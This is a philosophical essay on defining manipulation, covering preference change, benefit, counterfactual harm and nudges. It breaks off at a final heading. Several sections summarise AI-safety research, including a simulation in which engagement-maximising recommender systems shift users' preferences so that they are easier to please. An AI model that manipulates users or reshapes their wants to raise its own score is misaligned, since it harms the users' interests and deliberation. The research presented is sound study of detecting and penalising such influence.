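# Must manipulation change what its target wants, and may a definition of it ignore benefit?

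## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that philosophers usually distinguish from rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and from coercion, which works by force or threat. They agree on little else, and dispute which influences count as manipulation, what those influences have in common, and why manipulating someone is wrong when it is wrong. Two narrower questions bear on these disputes. The first is whether an influence must change what a person wants to count as manipulation. The second is whether a definition of manipulation may ignore any benefit to that person.

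*The Ethics of Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), gives a standard example. Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. So he might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his, or let her see that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y. Tonya is the target, the person the manipulator tries to influence.

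Suppose one of these tactics works and Tonya does X. If Irving nagged her, she may want exactly what she wanted before and have given in to get some peace. If he charmed her, she may have a new wish to please him. Does this difference affect whether he manipulated her? Now suppose that X was also better for her. In one version of the story, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving's tactic stops her. Does the benefit to her affect whether he manipulated her?

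### Three families of account

The answers depend partly on what one takes manipulation to be. Some accounts hold that it bypasses the target's reason. The clearest example is an imaginary subliminal message, "Drink Coke", that moves people to drink it without any deliberation. None of Irving's tactics cuts out Tonya's deliberation so completely, so defenders of the idea have loosened it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence a person's decision-making covertly, by exploiting its vulnerabilities. This definition mentions neither a change of preference nor a loss to the target. But people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulation, though these are hard to miss. Joseph Raz loosened the idea in another direction when he wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that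 person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On his wording, a corrupted decision is enough, even if the preferences behind it are intact. This version is too broad, since someone who dresses up for a first date is also attempting a non-rational influence.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, with deception as a special case. A deceiver gives his target a false belief, whereas a manipulator may give her any faulty mental state, such as guilt she has no cause to feel or the kind of unwarranted suspicion that Iago gives Othello. In Noggle's 1996 formulation, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A faulty belief is enough, even without a faulty desire. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the target falls short in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or are likely not in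 her self-interest in the circumstances. Defenders of trickery accounts disagree over whether the mental state must actually be faulty or only faulty in the manipulator's eyes. They also have difficulty with nagging and emotional blackmail, which need not involve anyone being mistaken.

Pressure accounts fit those cases best. On these accounts, the manipulator penalizes the target for not doing what the manipulator wants, but the penalty is too small to amount to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in their 1986 book on informed consent, describe a patient who needs a drug and a physician who makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses it. The patient is not convinced that taking the drug is best, but finds the physician awkward to resist and takes it. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation. The case is useful for both disputes because the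 drug is medically necessary and the patient need not come to want anything new for its own sake. Most defenders of pressure accounts claim only that such pressure is sufficient for manipulation, and allow that manipulation takes other forms.

Some authors define manipulation as trickery or pressure, since each covers cases that the other misses. Others doubt that any definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature people associate with manipulation is necessary or sufficient for it.

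All these proposals try to answer which influences are manipulative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the identification question. The evaluation question asks when manipulation is wrong, and why. An answer to one constrains the other. If manipulation is every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is absolutely wrong, then hardly any influence except rational persuasion is ever permissible, which few people would accept. Still, the questions are distinct. One can hold that Irving manipulated Tonya, that this counts against what he did, and that he was right to do it anyway because it kept her from an abuser. On that view his act was pro tanto wrong, meaning that there was a reason against it, but other reasons outweighed that one. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that even someone who adopts a moralized definition,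 on which manipulation is bad by the meaning of the word, can take this position.

### Three senses of "preference"

Disputes about whether manipulation changes preferences often depend on which sense of "preference" is meant. An example in Todd's *Manipulation* (2013), adapted from Joel Rudinow, helps to separate the senses. A man stands at a fork in the road and gets a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk. A driver asks him the way to Pinsk. To fill in the story, suppose she wants to spend the evening with family, has a sister in Pinsk and a cousin in Minsk, and would rather see her sister.

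The man points her down the road to Minsk, and she takes it. An observer who knows only where she drives would infer that she prefers Minsk to Pinsk. This is her revealed preference, the preference inferred from a person's choices. It differs from her actual preference, because she still wants to go to Pinsk and thinks she is on her way there.

In Todd's second version, the man says that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk and that she had better go to Minsk, so she now intends to go there. Her new belief has changed her overall preference (her ranking of the options all things considered) but not her basic preference (what she wants for its own sake). She still wants an evening with family and would still choose her sister's company over her cousin's, and if someone told her the truth, she would turn the car round.

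To change her basic preference, the man would have to do something else, such as talk to her for an hour and turn her against her sister, so that she no longer wanted to see her. Correcting her beliefs about the road would no longer make her go to Pinsk.

Rudinow thought that the man who gives false directions does not manipulate anyone, because he takes advantage of the travellers' goal without changing it. Todd replies that the man with the story about the accident does seem to change their goal, by deception, yet the travellers would probably report feeling duped rather than manipulated. "Goal" is as ambiguous here as "preference". The accident story changes the driver's destination but not her reason for setting out. Whether her preferences change also depends on how the options are described. Even the false directions change her overall ranking of the two roads, because she now believes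 that the other one leads to Pinsk, but they do not change her ranking of the two towns.

### The two stipulations

A stipulation is a decision to use a word in a certain way for a purpose, as opposed to a claim about what the word already means. The two at issue are these:

1. An influence can count as manipulation even if it leaves the target's preferences as they were.
2. Whether an influence counts as manipulation does not depend on whether it leaves the target better or worse off.

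The first uses the word "can", so it allows for manipulation that does change preferences. Its strength depends on the sense of "preference". Applied to basic preferences, it is modest, since it means only that the man at the fork might manipulate the driver without changing her feelings about her sister. Applied to revealed preferences, it is much bolder, because Irving might then manipulate Tonya successfully without changing what she chooses. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research (2025)*, a work on interface designs that steer their users, offers a definition between these two. It defines algorithmic manipulation as an intentional algorithmic attempt to change a person's behaviour, which succeeds when she does something she would not otherwise do. Success therefore requires a different choice but not a different basic preference, and the influence need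 not go against her will.

A definition that satisfies the second stipulation is benefit-neutral. Neither stipulation entails the other. Barnhill accepts the first, since she thinks a faulty belief is enough for manipulation, but her clause about self-interest conflicts with the second. Rudinow insists on a change of goals, but he defines manipulation in terms of deception or playing on a supposed weakness and doesn't mention how the target fares.

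The definition that comes closest to having both features is from AI safety research. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton and colleagues call a language system's communication manipulative if a human registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, for any of three reasons: her rational deliberation has been bypassed, she has adopted a faulty mental state, or she faces a penalty from the system for not complying. Either a faulty belief or a faulty desire would meet the second condition, so the definition does not require a change in what she wants. It also covers cases where the human benefits. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it may include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and say that they would rather be aware of such behaviour even where it helps the person.

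Their definition does require a benefit to the manipulator, in order to separate manipulation that a system's objective rewards from influence that occurs by error. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats the manipulator's incentives and the harm to the target as separate dimensions. Other definitions combine the two. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a work on social robots, defines manipulation as exploiting people's cognitive or affective processes in ways that primarily serve the objectives of the system or its designer "rather than the user's reflective interests". The second stipulation concerns the benefit to the target, which in the example is how the driver's evening in Minsk turns out, and the man at the fork gets his dollar whether it goes well or badly.

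The second stipulation excludes benefits only from the classification of an act. Someone who adopts it can ignore the benefit to Tonya when deciding whether Irving manipulated her, then conclude that the same benefit justified what he did. They need not accept the much stronger position that benefits are also irrelevant to moral judgement, which would mean that Irving wronged Tonya on balance however well things turned out for her. Kenton and colleagues expressly leave open whether manipulation is always wrong.

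Sometimes an author has only limited the scope of a study, which supports neither side. *Manipulation and the AI Act (2025)* gives the example of supermarkets that place fruit and vegetables at eye level and grants that some manipulation has beneficial intentions behind it, but it leaves the ethics of such nudges outside its scope.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind define manipulation without regard to whether its outcome benefits the target, although they use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. They distinguish two kinds of harm. In their view, manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts the target's deliberation. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds in changing her beliefs or behaviour and the change is detrimental to her self-interest. An influence that undermined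 a woman's reasoning and left her richer would therefore still be manipulation in their sense.

### What makes a stipulated definition defensible

A stipulated definition can be a bad one, even though it cannot be false in the way that a report of usage can. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes two standards for choosing between conceptions. A conception meets the narrow standard if it captures all and only the cases of manipulation. The broad standard also allows moral and practical reasons for choosing a conception, including the effects of adopting it. The narrow standard roughly corresponds to conserving the concept people already have, and the broad standard to improving it. Klenk asks both what manipulation is, as a folk concept, and what it should be.

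The usual way to test fit is to describe cases and ask whether the word applies, as Rudinow and Todd do with their travellers. Jongepier and Klenk list several reasons for caution, including that the intuitions may be peculiar to philosophers from Western, educated and rich societies, and that there may be no set of features that all cases share. They do not conclude that any definition is acceptable. A concept can have clear central cases and many borderline ones, and a definition that excluded Iago would be hard to defend whatever one thought about the man at the fork.

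Fitness for a purpose is a different matter, because a definition affects what people look for. Klenk compares conceptions to searchlights. Designers who take manipulation to be hidden influence will look for concealment and may overlook a subscription that is tedious to cancel, because its victims know what is happening. He also sees a moral problem. If manipulation has to be hidden, then exposing it ends it. This invites the response that potential victims should get better at spotting it, when regulators ought to be dealing with the perpetrators.

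The definition from Kenton and colleagues shows how the two standards can conflict. They concede that it may be too broad, since it might include jokes and stories with plot twists, but they defend the breadth on grounds of safety. Klenk objects on grounds of purpose as well as fit, because designers who work from so broad a conception may face too many requirements. Breadth that suits someone monitoring a chatbot could be a serious defect in a statute that imposes penalties. Anyone who defends either stipulation as useful therefore has to say what it is useful for. The freedom to stipulate also has a limit. People ordinarily call an influence manipulation partly to condemn it, and an author who redefines the word to cover harmless influences cannot keep relying on that condemnation.

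Harm links the two stipulations. Irving left Tonya worse off if she fares worse than she would have without him. If he has changed what she wants, we also have to decide which of her preferences to judge by.

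## Why it is hard to say whether a manipulated person was harmed

To say that Irving left Tonya worse off is to compare her life with one she did not live. Philosophers usually make this comparison with the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes as the most widely accepted definition. On this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off without it.

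The account handles ordinary cases well. The man at the fork harmed the driver, since without his false directions she would have spent the evening with the sister whose company she prefers. Irving benefited Tonya if she would otherwise have gone back to her abusive partner. A victim also doesn't have to end up badly off. A thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner, even though she is still rich.

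### Pre-emption and omission

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the account implies that Alice did not harm him. Almost any manipulator with competitors could use this problem, known as pre-emption, as an excuse. For example, the maker of an app that talked a lonely man into spending his savings could argue that another app would have done the same.

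If harming someone means leaving him worse off than he would otherwise have been, then failing to benefit him can count as harming him. This is the problem of omission. If Alice thinks about giving Bob her golf clubs but decides to keep them, the account implies that she harmed him, because he would have been better off with them. Similarly, if a man lies to a driver about the road to Pinsk, the account implies that a passer-by who knew the road and did not bother to tell her harmed her just as much as the liar did.

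Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who considered both problems very serious and concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace with better-behaved notions. Others have kept the notion of harm but define it without the comparison. Elizabeth Harman holds that one harms someone by causing her pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Matthew Hanser identifies harm with losing some quantity of a basic good or being prevented from gaining it.

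Richens and colleagues object that Harman's account only hides the comparison, because the formal methods for determining causes rely on counterfactuals. The account also fails to count the lottery winner as harmed, since he is in no bad state. It would probably fail to count the driver too, if she had a pleasant evening with her cousin. Hanser's account identifies the loss but cannot attribute it to anyone, so it does not distinguish a patient whom the doctor killed from one who died of the disease, and we need that distinction to say what a manipulator did to his target.

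The remaining option is to keep the comparison and be more careful about causes and baselines. Both papers do this, but they differ on how.

### The formula for harm and benefit

Richens and colleagues start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others and on chance. Given what happened to a particular person, such a model yields the probability of what would have happened to her under a different action. They then choose a default action to serve as the baseline. For an action *a* in circumstances *x* with outcome *y*, the harm is

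h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

*ā* is the default action and *y** is an outcome it might have had. The sum runs over all such outcomes (for continuous outcomes it becomes an integral). *P* is the probability that the default action would have led to *y**, given everything that actually happened to this person. *U* is her utility, which measures how well an outcome satisfies her preferences. The difference in utilities is how much better off she would have been under the default. The "max" replaces this difference with zero wherever she would have been no better off, so only losses count.

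The formula for benefit reverses the subtraction and counts only gains. Harm and benefit therefore stay separate, but Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

Their medical example shows why the separation matters. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in all. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee, so the survival rate is also 80%.

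Survival counts as 1, death as 0, and no treatment is the default. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so its harm is zero. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so the harm to her is 0.5. Since a fifth of patients die after treatment 2, its expected harm is 0.1. The same model gives each treatment's expected benefit, which is the probability that a patient would have died without it but survives with it.

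| | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Someone who looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues express a preference for the first by subtracting a penalty for harm from the utility: V = U − λh, where h is the harm and λ measures aversion to it. The two treatments tie at λ = 0, but at λ = 1 treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. An agent with harm aversion λ accepts an extra unit of expected harm only for at least 1 + λ units of expected benefit.

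The penalty can matter a lot in practice. Richens and colleagues applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, learned from clinical trial data. Compared with the dose that relieved symptoms most, a somewhat lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

Average outcomes can be a misleading guide to whether manipulation harmed anyone. If the users of an app are as content on average as everyone else, the app may have had no effect on any of them, or it may have made some much worse off and others better off. Telling these cases apart requires a model of how each person would have fared without the app, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it.

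### Default actions and default utilities

Richens and colleagues deal with omission by choosing the default action to fit the question. Alice owes Bob nothing, so her default is to keep the clubs. She kept them, so the harm is zero. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him.

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by restricting the comparison to certain causal paths. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, by taking his clubs, and indirectly, by leaving Eve nothing to steal. If we disregard the indirect path, the theft makes Bob worse off, because he loses his clubs. Two further cases show that no single policy on when to disregard the indirect path works for both. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which stops a better thief from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob because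 she has no other way to save him from death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that Alice did not. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting. They conclude that "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until we specify which harm we mean. The same ambiguity arises if Irving makes Tonya miserable with guilt and so keeps her away from her abuser.

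Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as a threshold. An action harms someone if her outcome falls below the threshold and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have turned out even worse for her.

Their notion of cause is broader than "without this, that would not have happened", because it lets us hold some of the actual facts fixed while varying the action. This handles cases of pre-emption. In one of Bradley's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. The threshold handles cases of omission.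 A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect one, but does no harm where nobody expects tips.

The two groups have criticized each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than her original illness. The doctor plainly harmed her. But if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action, and the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and carries no moral approval. To find out what the drug did to the patient, one should compare it with no drug. Beckers and colleagues also complain that the freedom to choose causal paths lets a modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who measure the effects of treatments also have to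 pick a control group and decide which pathways to include.

Richens and colleagues also argue that the threshold definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper shoots the soldier. He would have died either way. Yet if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have saved him, so under the threshold definition the officer's inaction is a cause of his death and therefore a harm.

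The definition can also miss real harm. Suppose Bob has a dollar, Alice steals money from him with his credit card, and Eve repays it all out of pity, so he still has his dollar. If the threshold is a dollar, the definition implies that Alice did not harm him. To avoid this result, the threshold would have to rise with the amount she stole, which is hard to justify.

Richens and colleagues can easily answer the objection from the allergic patient by changing the default action, but then whether the patient counts as harmed depends on a baseline that somebody has to choose. The repaid theft is harder to answer, because a single threshold has to apply to everything that happened to Bob. Both groups decline to give a general rule for choosing defaults, and both regard this flexibility as an advantage.

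Whether Irving harmed Tonya depends on the baseline against which we compare what he did. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case of Seana Shiffrin's in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. Veronica did no harm if the baseline is drowning, but she did if it is a rescue that leaves the arm intact. Similarly, Irving may have benefited Tonya compared with saying nothing, and harmed her compared with an honest conversation that would have worked just as well.

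### When the influence changes the yardstick

In all these cases the victim's preferences do not change. The patient wants to live whichever treatment she gets, so we can use one utility function to compare the actual outcome with the alternative. When an influence changes what someone wants, we no longer have a single utility function for that comparison.

Suppose a user values an evening of reading at 8 and an evening of watching videos at 5. A recommender system, which selects what to show her, shifts these values to 4 and 9, and she watches videos. Without the recommender, her values would have drifted to 6 and 6, and she would have read out of habit. Did the recommender harm her?

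| Values used to judge | Reading | Watching | Result of watching instead of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her old values | 8 | 5 | Loss of 3 |
| Her new values | 4 | 9 | Gain of 5 |
| The values she would have drifted to | 6 | 6 | No difference |

We know what she did that evening, what she would have done otherwise, and how much she would have valued each option at each stage. The formula still gives a harm of 3, a benefit of 5, or neither, depending on which values we enter for *U*.

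One might instead judge each evening by the values she would have during it. Watching then gives her 9 and reading with her drifted tastes gives her 6, so she gains 3. But this assumes that a 9 on her new scale means more satisfaction than a 6 on the other, and a shift in her tastes might also have stretched the scale. A default utility does not avoid this problem because, as a threshold, it also needs a scale. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's own utility function but do not insist on it. They suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, the parent's utility function may be the better one to use.

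### Initial preferences and natural shifts

Researchers who want to restrain recommender systems have had to choose a baseline for judging changes in a user's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose two. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call a "very crude" baseline, since people change their minds all the time without interference. The second is her natural preference shift, which is ideally how her preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the available content herself. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the researchers approximate her with one who receives random recommendations.

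They then measure how much more a user values her chosen items under the preferences the system gave her than under the baseline. In the invented example, watching is worth 9 to the user now, 5 by her initial values and 6 by her natural ones, so the gaps are 4 and 3. Either gap would be a reason to investigate the shift, but neither measures harm, because by her natural values she lost nothing by watching.

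Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. They compared three systems: one pursued immediate engagement, one was trained to maximize engagement over time, and a third also had to recommend items that were valuable by the two baselines. They measured the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| System | By the preferences it induced | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
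|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that did best by the preferences it had induced did worst by the other two standards. This shows that a system can score well by making people easier to please. It does not show that real platforms do this, because the simulation was designed so that a long-term system would gain by shifting preferences.

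Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid ranking preferences. They call a person's preferences a delicate state, meaning that they are easy to manipulate and that it is hard to specify a good target for them. Their method removes the system's incentive to influence that state by scoring each action as if the preferences would follow a "natural distribution" that the action cannot affect. Designers can obtain this distribution by simulating a policy they trust, adopting a rule for how preferences tend to evolve, or freezing preferences at their current values.

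In a simulated recommender, all three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences. Some drift remained even under random recommendations, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. This is a problem for using the natural shift as a baseline, because a random recommender influences people even though it has no aims. What they come to want under it is not what they would want if left alone.

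In their 2023 paper on characterizing manipulation, Carroll and colleagues find problems with both baselines for identifying harm. If any departure from someone's initial state is harmful, then a news service harms its readers by informing them. Comparing people with how they would have changed without the recommender allows for natural shifts, but it relies on an unstated value judgement. Some users might become more polarized on their own, and it is not obvious that a system should preserve that. It is also unclear whether having no recommender means random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all.

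The problem of pre-emption returns when there is a competitor. If a rival service would also have shifted the user's values to 4 and 9, those are her natural values, and by that standard the first recommender had no effect on her.

### The earlier self and the later self

The same problem arises in the debate about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". L. A. Paul and Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that this test has a problem when the nudge leads to an experience that changes a person's values, since she may then approve of the nudge only because it changed her. In the invented example, the user who now values watching at 9 would thank the recommender, while the user who valued reading at 8 would have objected.

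One reason to rely on the earlier self's judgement is that the influence did not shape it. But if that judgement always decided the matter, a teacher who gave a bored teenager a love of music would have harmed him by the standards he held when he was bored. The later self has to live with the result, which is a reason to rely on her judgement instead. If her approval is enough to rule out harm, though, a manipulator can avoid being said to have harmed her by changing her so much that she approves.

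One way to take both into account is to ask about meta-preferences, a person's preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If the user in the example had said that she wanted to read less and enjoy films more, the shift would seem to benefit her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that platforms have a conflict of interest in acting on the answers, and that it may be wrong to respect some meta-preferences. A user's answers before and after the change can also conflict, which leaves the original question open.

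To resolve such conflicts, Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that someone whose values will change should decide by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. He has since applied the idea to nudges. In the example, equal weights for the old and new values give reading 6 and watching 7, so the user gained slightly. If the old values get more than five eighths of the weight, she lost. The method requires that utilities be measured on the same scale for both selves, an assumption that Carroll and colleagues note is still disputed.

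Manipulation makes the weights especially hard to set, because the manipulator has helped to create one of the selves whose utilities we average. We could justify giving that self less weight, or none, only if we already knew that the influence was manipulation. But if manipulation is defined partly by the harm it does, we cannot know that until we have measured the harm.

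## The case that manipulation works by changing what people want

One argument for requiring a change of preference is that it distinguishes manipulation from coercion and deception. A coercer changes his target's options, a deceiver changes her beliefs, and, on this view, a manipulator changes what she wants. This would explain why Rudinow denied that the man who gives false directions manipulates anyone. Without some such requirement, we might end up calling any influence we dislike "manipulation".

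A more serious argument is that changing someone's wants is the deepest way to interfere with her. The driver who ends up in Minsk will be furious when she learns the truth, and someone who gives in to nagging may resent it the same evening. Both can still judge what happened by the wants they started with. Suppose the man at the fork had instead turned the driver against her sister. She would go to Minsk gladly, and if he later explained how he had done it, she might thank him. By changing what she wanted, he would also have removed her grounds for complaint. He wouldn't have to keep up the pressure either, because she would go on acting on her new preference after he left.

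This argument is strongest when the change is total, which it rarely is. The driver still has her memories, her other relatives and perhaps a dislike of people who meddle in families, and any of these could lead her to object. Most people whose wants have changed keep some basis for criticizing the change. The argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that the target's approval is poor evidence that nobody manipulated her, which is close to Paul and Sunstein's point about nudges.

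### Wants as evidence

Other people also rely on this evidence. If customers keep buying a product, economists tend to infer that the product benefits them, and if nobody protests against a policy, politicians infer that people accept it. Anyone who can shape what people want can make these inferences unreliable.

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, partly through advertising. He called this the dependence effect, and he was answering the usual defence of ever-higher production, that it satisfies people's wants. He described advertising as "the manipulation of consumer desire" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and compared its target to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts, then for orange squash. We would hardly credit the demons with meeting a need if they also sold him the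 shirts.

Friedrich Hayek answered in 1961 that the conclusion does not follow. He argued that very few wants are innate, perhaps only those for food, shelter and sex, and that people learn almost all the rest from those around them. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any. If a desire were unimportant because others had produced it, all of culture would be unimportant. Hayek granted that producers influence tastes, but he denied that any one of them determines what a particular consumer wants, since each is one influence among many.

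Hayek's reply succeeds against the claim that produced wants don't matter. It does less to show that all ways of producing them are equally acceptable, and later philosophers took up that question. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that a desire can be a person's own wherever it came from, if he accepts it on reflection. If an advertisement leads a man to dye his hair, and he is content to be someone who wants to look younger, the desire is his. Arrington also thought that to control someone's behaviour, an advertiser would have to set out to secure everything necessary for the purchase. Most advertisers only attach a product to desires that their customers already have.

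Roger Crisp objected in 1987 that a man may accept a desire only because he does not know how he got it. Most people want not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. If the man learned that the advertisement had influenced him by hidden suggestion, he might well disown the wish to look younger. On Crisp's view, the desire is therefore not fully his own, even while he is content with it.

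The disagreement is partly about facts. Arrington held that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience. Michael Phillips, who collected a large body of evidence in 1997, concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its power. These conclusions weaken Galbraith's complaint about the economy, but Crisp's argument still applies to any advertisement that works the way he describes.

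Steven Lukes applied the same reasoning to politics in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Some political scientists looked for power only in open disputes, where they could see who got their way. Others also counted the power to keep a dispute off the agenda. Lukes thought both groups missed the most effective form of power, which is to shape people's perceptions and preferences so that they never have a grievance. If it works, there is no conflict to observe, so an investigator who looks only for conflict will report a consensus.

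To distinguish a consensus of this kind from a genuine one, Lukes appealed to what people would want if they could choose with relative autonomy. One of his examples was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana towns. East Chicago acted against pollution in 1949, but Gary, which US Steel dominated, did so only in 1962. Lukes argued that people would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal, so we may assume that Gary's residents had an interest in clean air even when they did not press for it.

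That assumption is easy to accept, but the example does not show that anyone changed what the residents wanted. They may have wanted clean air all along and kept quiet because they feared for their jobs or saw no hope of success. James Scott made this objection more generally in 1990, arguing that subordinate people often hide their grievances from the powerful. Lukes also defined exercising power as affecting people contrary to their interests, which tied the shaping of preferences to harm. In the 2005 edition he conceded that this definition was too narrow, because power over people can also serve their interests.

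### Rewriting a whole person

Philosophers of free will discuss the extreme case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls global manipulation. It involves reprogramming all or most of someone's mental states, usually by brain surgery, indoctrination or magic. Some use it in a "manipulation argument" against the view that people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do. They argue that if someone with implanted values is not free, neither is someone whose values are the inevitable result of events before her birth.

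One of the best-known cases is from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is as talented but has other interests and publishes less. Their dean hires brainwashers, who study Ann and, without Beth's knowledge, give Beth the same values overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work. When she reflects on her new values, she endorses them as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers.

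Mele thinks Beth's desires are less her own than Ann's, even though both women endorse their desires on reflection. He concludes that autonomy depends on how a person came to have her values as well as on her present attitude to them. Harry Frankfurt, whose work inspired many accounts based on endorsement, disagreed. He held that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, she is responsible for what she then does.

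Beth is probably the best case for the deep-interference argument, because she keeps very little of the old outlook from which she could object. She also need not be worse off, since her new life may be more successful and just as happy. Yet what the dean did is disturbing, which suggests that he wronged her by changing her values, however her life turns out.

It is uncertain how much this tells us about Irving and Tonya. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that few philosophers have explored the connection between ordinary and global manipulation. Mele's case also stipulates a technique that works perfectly, whereas people who flatter or frighten others have to use the desires their targets already have.

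A later example of Mele's challenges the idea that manipulation must *change* what someone wants. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess called Diana designs a zygote so that Ernie, the man who grows from it, will perform a particular action thirty years later. Ernie has exactly the wants Diana intended, but he had no earlier wants for her to change. Anyone who thinks she manipulated him has to say that a manipulator can produce preferences as well as change them.

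### Nudges

The same thing happens in hospitals. A surgeon has to describe the risks of an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients choose it more often when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die. A patient who has never thought about the operation may have no preference until the surgeon speaks. If the surgeon cites the survival rate to get her to agree, he has shaped her preference without overturning an earlier one.

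Defenders of nudges sometimes reply that a surgeon has to frame the choice somehow, so choosing the frame deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers with the example of Jones, who is taking a crowded subway train to a job interview. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but this does not entitle Jones to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

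In a 2015 article on nudges, *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences*, Jason Hanna suggested that manipulation, or at least certain types of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that affect the target's deliberation for the worse. By this definition, even though the surgeon gave the patient a preference, he manipulated her only if his description made her think less well about the operation. It might have helped her think better, if she was otherwise too frightened of surgery to take in how safe it was.

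People who design nudges often defend them by saying that they influence only behaviour. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, reply that behaviour and preference affect each other. People often come to like something after doing it, so a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level may end up with customers who prefer salad. If this is right, an influence aimed only at a single choice can still change what someone wants, and the deep-interference argument applies more widely than it first appears.

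### Systems that learn what people like

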